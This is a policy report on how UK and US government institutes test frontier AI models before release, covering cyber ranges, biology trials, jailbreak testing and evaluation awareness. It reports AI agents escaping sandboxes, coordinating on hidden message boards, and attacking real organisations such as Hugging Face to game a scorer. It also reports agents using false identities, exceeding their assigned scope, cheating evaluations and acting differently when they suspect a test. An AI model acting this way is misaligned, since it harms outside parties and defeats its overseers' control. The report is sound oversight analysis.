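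During the test, AISI limits information to named groups of staff who need it. It gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise its own code name. These precautions protect against leaks by people, but the models under test also pose a security risk. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year, AISI disclosed a more serious failure, in which agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It published an account of its security changes on 1 October and said that work remained.

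### The private report and the public one

AISI aims to report to the developer before release, and the developer then decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead. According to Beaumont, red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work across many harmful requests. He says that AISI's work with developers led to "concrete mitigations". Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that both companies also described the collaboration publicly. Their accounts corroborate that the exchange took place, though AISI and both companies have reason to present it as a success.

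AISI's stated policy in 2024 was to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary and sensitive material, and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and more than 30 by December 2025. By then its blog had published reports on only a few named models, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and three later Claude models. Much of the rest of its findings appeared in the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which used two years of tests to describe how capabilities were changing. Ministers can use these trends to judge how quickly to prepare, but they are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to use a particular product.

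AISI published reports on named models more often in 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. The joint report with CAISI on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on AISI's blog about six weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported a pause in CAISI's publications, so whatever instruction CAISI had received did not prevent that report.

AISI is more open about its software. It has released Inspect, the program it uses to run evaluations, along with dozens of the tests. Outsiders can check how the software works without seeing the most sensitive questions. The American order has not led to any comparable release.

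### What AISI looks for, and who helps

AISI chooses subjects by considering where the potential harm is greatest, where government has knowledge that others lack, and whether someone else is already doing the work. For each danger, it tries to map the steps from a model's ability to actual harm. If the concern is an inexperienced poisoner, for example, the test prompts should read as if a novice wrote them, because an expert would ask better questions and get more useful answers.

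The subjects AISI tests have changed since 2023. At Bletchley, it showed an experiment in which a model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. AISI's remit has excluded such work since the institute was renamed in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament, a minister assigned this work to other programmes and listed fraud and child sexual abuse among AISI's concerns, alongside weapons and cyber-attacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

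AISI's remit still includes effects on society. Its *About* page lists research on how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards and several kinds of loss of control, such as a model copying itself or evading oversight. In 2025 AISI published a study in *Science* on AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants.

The cyber-only threshold of order 14409 is much narrower than AISI's remit. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below it, though CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements. The two countries differ more clearly on persuasion, which neither American channel lists among its subjects. Still, AISI's published reports on individual models in 2026 are mostly about cyber capabilities, so they are closer to the American priority than its remit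 would suggest.

AISI draws much of its expertise from elsewhere in government. It builds on the knowledge of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national technical authority on cyber security, and works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps it assess the risks of frontier models, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined whether the software industry's process for reporting security bugs could work for flaws in AI safeguards.

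People and information also move between these bodies. Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, before he ran AISI. In 2025 the institute held exercises and briefings with national security partners to prepare them for new capabilities. So the NSA's British counterparts contribute to the work but have no formal power to designate a model.

### Candour without powers

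Supporters of the voluntary system argue that companies tell an adviser things they would keep from a regulator. A developer that finds a hole in its safeguards gains by showing it to AISI, which may help close it. If AISI could block the release, the same disclosure would put the launch at risk, and the company's lawyers would probably hand over only what the law required. The non-public tools and safeguard details that Anthropic and OpenAI provided fit this argument. Beaumont says, more simply, that developers cooperate because the tests are rigorous and reproducible.

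AISI has never had legal powers over developers, so none of this shows that having them would have lost it access. Parliament could also give AISI a right to obtain models but leave release decisions to the companies, and developers would then still have much of their reason to be frank. AISI seemed to want more than goodwill in November 2024, when it welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing as a step towards "the power and independence" it needed.

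AISI's dependence on companies for access could also affect what it publishes, since a company embarrassed by one report can withhold its next model. There is some evidence against this. On 28 September 2026, while its access to OpenAI's newest models was in doubt, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. But one critical report isn't enough to tell what AISI may have left out of others.

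It is hard to establish how often relying on companies' goodwill failed before that month. AISI said it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, but the first results it published, described in its *Fourth progress report* that May, came from models already available to the public. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Jackson, confirmed that AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. In November 2024 AISI named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "among" the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. It did not mention Amazon, Meta, Mistral or Inflection, which had also agreed at Bletchley to deepen access to unreleased models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute*. These companies may have cooperated quietly, or had nothing that AISI wanted to test.

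The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Microsoft among four companies that promised AISI pre-release access before the Bletchley summit, yet AISI did not announce its partnership with Microsoft until two and a half years later. AISI's blog doesn't list the models that AISI requested but did not get, or got too late to test fully, so outsiders can't calculate how often companies refuse access.

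Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026. This was apparently the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI may therefore sometimes need the US government's consent as well as the developer's cooperation to test a model.

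## What the government tests measure and what they have found

AISI and CAISI test how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, and whether it does harmful things without being asked. To assess how much it could help, they give it cyber tasks, run it against simulated company networks, test its chemical and biological knowledge, and try to get past its safeguards. To see whether it does harm unasked, they study what it does while working on an assignment. The most detailed published results are on cyber-attacks, where a computer can check whether the model succeeded.

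### Single cyber tasks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a small computer system that has a security weakness. The model gets instructions, some software tools and a limited number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. It succeeds if it retrieves the flag. Testers repeat each task, about five times for recent models, and report the average success rate.

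AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

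The score for Mythos Preview therefore differed by more than four points between two AISI reports, which is more than the gap between the two models in the second report. A change in the set of tasks might explain this. Either way, the figures don't show which of the two models is better at hacking, though both scored well above GPT-5.4, at 52.4%. Each task isolates one skill, and the testers know that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker has to find a weakness first, and there may not be one. A score of 73% therefore doesn't mean a 73% chance of breaking into a company.

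To track progress over time, AISI converts the task results into a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the estimated time a human expert would need. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, a rate that would increase the horizon almost sixfold in a year. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is dropped from the data. It is close to the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculates for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit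 that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the tasks could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI had limited both to a small token budget. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

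### Simulated network attacks

Breaking into a real network can take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to link them. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model works alone. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network of a small, weakly defended company and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps the model completed and whether it finished.

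In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, although Digital Watch gives 2 of 10, from the institute's first report on that model.

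AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The result may overstate its chances against a company with better defences, because the range had no security team trying to stop the model and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result may also understate what the model can do, because performance was still improving at the token budget of 100 million, and an attacker with more money could let it continue.

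### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 30%. Its underlying rate, the share it would complete over thousands of attempts, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with what the testers saw.

If the underlying rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in ten is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of ten. For three successes, the bottom of the interval is the value of p at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The top is the value at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving for both gives 7% and 65%. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

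| Result | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Together the versions succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts, with three successes for one and six for the other. Dividing those 9 successes between them at random would give a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time, so the results on "The Last Ones" don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. Its success on "Cooling Tower", where the earlier version got stuck, makes an improvement more likely.

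An official deciding whether to release Mythos Preview could conclude from this evidence that the model can complete the whole attack, since a single success shows that, but not that it usually fails. If the rule were to hold back any model with an underlying success rate above 50%, the official couldn't classify either version, because both intervals include 50%. The official also couldn't treat a model that failed all ten attempts as safe, because its underlying success rate might still be as high as 31%.

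About 80 attempts would narrow the interval around a 30% result to roughly ten percentage points either side. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps an evaluation running where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough.

Even with a precise rate, the official would still have to judge how much risk it implies when attackers can try again. At an underlying rate of 7%, about ten independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. That is more worrying if attempts take little effort and nobody is watching the network, and less so if the first failed attempt alerts a security team. The interval also covers only chance variation between repeated runs on the same range, not how closely the range resembles a real company.

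### A harder network

AISI knew in April that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted routes for the attacker, and the model had to take control of the research section without any login details.

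On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so even with a small sample this comparison is much firmer than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

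GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, the figure many headlines used. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

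AISI wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). A larger budget, better software tools or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. But several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a real company. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Nobody was monitoring the network, AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons, and the company had no cloud services or real users. The result is therefore a floor for what the models can do in that network, but not for what they could do against a company with a competent security team.

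Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

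Sceptics of these scores point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, records this objection. The lack of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about ability, because the public versions of such models have safeguards and criminals need time to adopt new tools. The objection had also lost some force by December, when The Jakarta Post reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it did not say which models the attackers had used.

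### Chemical and biological tests

Testers can let a model attack a fake company but can't ask it to make a real weapon, so chemical and biological tests use substitutes. The cheapest substitute is a set of hundreds of questions marked by computer. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that its knowledge would be enough for a novice to do the laboratory work, where much of the difficulty lies in handling materials and noticing what has gone wrong.

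Longer tasks get closer to this. The model might have to plan a harmless experiment or explain why one failed, and specialists mark the answer. A human uplift study goes further by measuring how much a model improves people's results. If 30% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with ordinary internet access and 45% complete it with a model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Evaluators still have to argue that the harmless task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one.

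Outsiders can see much less of the chemistry and biology results than of the cyber results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers both fields, but the institute's two biology publications of October 2026 were about specialised tools and safeguards. In one, AISI tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool is less effective, because a user could have an agent rebuild it. In the other, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found this filtering effective and selective, but further training might undo it.

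### Attempts to defeat safeguards

To test safeguards, testers leave the model's protections on, send requests it should refuse, and vary their approach until it complies or they run out of time. They record whether the model gave harmful help, how many kinds of request the method works on, and how much effort it took. A long search suggests that casual misuse will fail, but it can't prove that the safeguards are unbreakable, and the effort may fall sharply when someone automates the search. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

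CAISI's best-documented result of this kind concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could operate a computer and use websites where the user had logged in. In July 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.

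If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported two harmless bugs. The result depended on people who understood both conventional software security and the weaknesses of AI agents, and who had time to try again.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

In July 2026 AISI unexpectedly came across dangerous behaviour while comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The models had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's human maintainer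 refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves. The confidence-interval method requires independent runs, but most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The results show that the behaviour is possible, but AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely it is in other conditions.

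The test setup partly caused this behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection, though OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as off limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

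In a later test, AISI studied similar behaviour without the internet connection. It again switched off the cyber classifiers and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, gave GPT-6 Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI measured how often a model went outside the scope of its assignment and completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by corrupting software the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

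GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, so part of the 29.2% may reflect how it interpreted an ambiguous answer. But the model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the assignment to listed, local systems. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

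OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its own alignment evaluations. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings can both be correct, because OpenAI was summarising many situations, while AISI looked closely at one, with the filters off and an easy task unavailable. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI published its contrary finding less than three weeks later, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose some of the settings.

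Uninstructed behaviour also affects the ordinary scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets a flag by exploiting a mistake in the test, an automatic marker may credit it with a skill it didn't use. Testers have to read the record of what the model did to find out how it got the flag.

### Chinese and open-weight models

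Governments usually test open-weight models after their release. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. CAISI had earlier found security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which are separate from a model's ability to hack.

AISI also measured how many months open models lag behind closed ones. It found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reported that Haigh used a similar figure, four to six months, to predict that open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra would probably appear during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put the first of them between January and March 2027, if the gap stays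 the same and developers keep publishing their strongest models.

Customers can't buy GPT-6 Astra in the form that AISI tested. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train its safeguards away, so the tests with safeguards switched off give some idea of what the public could have within a year.

### Which results came before release

AISI and CAISI can test a model before release and publish their report afterwards, so the date of a report does not reliably show when the developer learned of a problem.

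| Test | Timing | Documented fix |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI had early access, but attacked the released product | OpenAI reports resolving the flaws |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before deployment, according to AISI; published after Anthropic announced the model | None in AISI's report |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | After Anthropic had released Mythos 5 | AISI changed its own testing |
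| GPT-6 Astra in simulation, September 2026 | Tested before release; published more than three weeks after it | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December 2026 | Published about two weeks after public release | None reported |

UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* gives the date of GPT-6.2 Astra's release. It also reports OpenAI's reply that the public version has stricter limits and requires a separate check for access to cyber functions. OpenAI did not present these measures as a response to AISI's result.

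After the July incident, AISI began building finer internet-access controls into its cyber ranges, and staff now have to justify granting access. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

Tests of security and safeguards led to the clearest fixes to developers' products. These fixes addressed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the vulnerabilities that AISI, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, found in 2025 in the companies' protections against biological misuse. Such tests identify a specific fault that engineers can repair. A high score on a cyber range does not identify a comparable fault, because the same skill lets a model find weaknesses for a defender.

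## What testing before release misses

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations while the models were still being tested by their developers. A check at release comes too late to prevent such damage. It also misses other dangers when the test results are misleading, when the model changes afterwards, or when nobody submits the model for testing.

### Damage done during testing

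Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks built around software vulnerabilities. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

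The sandboxes shared one opening, a service for installing software packages. During training runs in May, agents discovered that they could use it to leave notes for each other, and later that they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI closed these routes in early July, but by 8 July agents had found new ones. They set up another message board, collected login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and broke into the company's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

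Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the flags, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

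OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. OpenAI did not link its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

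The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds tests for Anthropic, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so that it was available. A third model, built for internal research, attacked another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

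Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a government team doing 122 runs would have roughly a 0.5% chance of seeing one such event. But AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs that July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so the two rates aren't comparable, but the gap suggests that the frequency depends heavily on the set-up.

A release check comes too late for several reasons. Order 14409 gives the government access for at most 30 days before trusted partners get a model, but OpenAI's agents started their first message board on 12 May, two months before the break-in. The model that did most of the damage had no release date to count back from. OpenAI at first described it as a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but said in its August reports that it had never intended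 to release the model. One of Anthropic's three models was also not meant for general release. Even when a company plans a release, the harm can happen during the tests that are supposed to inform the decision.

A developer's own controls may not reliably secure its laboratory, although a defender of the present system could argue that this is their job and was never the purpose of release testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. The June alert is a bigger problem for the defender's argument, because staff looked into it and let the run continue.

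### The October guidance

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 were the US government's first attempt to cover this stage in detail. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the guidance was particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack closely fits that description.

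The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so a criminal hijacking an agent with a hidden instruction is an ordinary cyber-attack, not a control incident. National Law Review describes the AI system as the source of a control incident rather than the target, as it would be in a conventional security incident. The agencies also define near-misses, which would have covered the activity OpenAI noticed in May if that activity had gone no further.

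Several of the practices address mistakes that OpenAI or Anthropic had made:

- Allow agents to contact only an approved list of addresses, and assume that they will often find any misconfiguration.
- Monitor agents' reasoning and actions as well as the network, and make sure the agents can't interfere with the monitors.
- When an incident occurs, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones.
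- Restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those who were not the final target.

If OpenAI had followed the third and fourth of these, its agents would probably not have been running ExploitGym on 8 July.

The guidance is voluntary, though National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the advice is for laboratories and does little for the outsiders they harm. The co-founder counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. Mitiga has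 a commercial interest in the problem, but the objection is fair, because Hugging Face was not training or evaluating an agent when it was attacked and could not have learned what to do from a document about how to run tests.

### Ability that a short test doesn't find

If elicitation is incomplete, a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the usual method of testing agents one at a time. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing a single agent can therefore badly underestimate what a group can do. As a simplified example, suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and any one agent has a 10% chance of making each. An agent working alone makes all three about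 once in a thousand attempts. If 50 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 98%. The actual gain would be smaller, because real agents tend to fail at the same points and get in each other's way, as OpenAI's did.

Tests that give agents little computing time could similarly miss dangerous behaviour as well as ability. Agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier strategies as their reasoning effort increased.

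Testers can respond by running groups of agents, spending more on each run and treating the score as a minimum. Officials could also set their threshold for concern well below the level they consider dangerous. They would have to use judgement to decide how far below, because no one can measure how much ability a test failed to elicit. A wide margin will delay some harmless models.

### Models that recognise a test

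If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured this ability by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

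Models also mention that they might be in a test without being asked. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model probably recognised tests more often than that, since it may do so without mentioning it. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in preliminary tests that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

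In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company involved was real, but it did not stop in any of them, and in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. There were only a few runs, but they show that a model's belief about whether it is in a test can affect what it does, even when the belief is wrong.

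When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results remain more reliable than others. If it takes over a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Failure at a dangerous task is also harder to interpret, since the model might have held back. Testers can look for both problems by reading the model's reasoning and comparing its behaviour in more and less realistic settings, though more realism can also make it harder for a model to tell when it has left the test environment.

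### Test scores and real harm

AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether models that do well on such tests can also help novices in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models or ordinary internet access only. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

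This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that high scores on biology questions don't translate into practical help, because very few participants succeeded. About four of the 77 people with AI help did, and five of the 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to about seven points higher, so the trial doesn't rule out that the models doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to over 13%. Participants with AI help also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI help, though that difference could also be due to chance.

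The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. An official can reasonably conclude that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial gives little guidance on what an experienced biologist could do with a newer model. It does show that a government restricting a model because of its score on a written test needs a further argument connecting that score to harm.

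### Changes after release

Testers examine a model with particular instructions, tools, filters and limits on computing. The developer can change any of these, or the model itself, after release. AISI lists web access and newly discovered ways round the safeguards among its reasons to retest.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how much a model's set-up matters. It built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, then ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100. For a critic of pre-release testing, this means that results obtained with safeguards off may greatly exaggerate the danger of the product on sale, and that changing only the surrounding software could make a model that passed its tests much more dangerous. OpenAI is describing its own safeguards,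 and the figure comes from one evaluation, so it may not hold for other risks.

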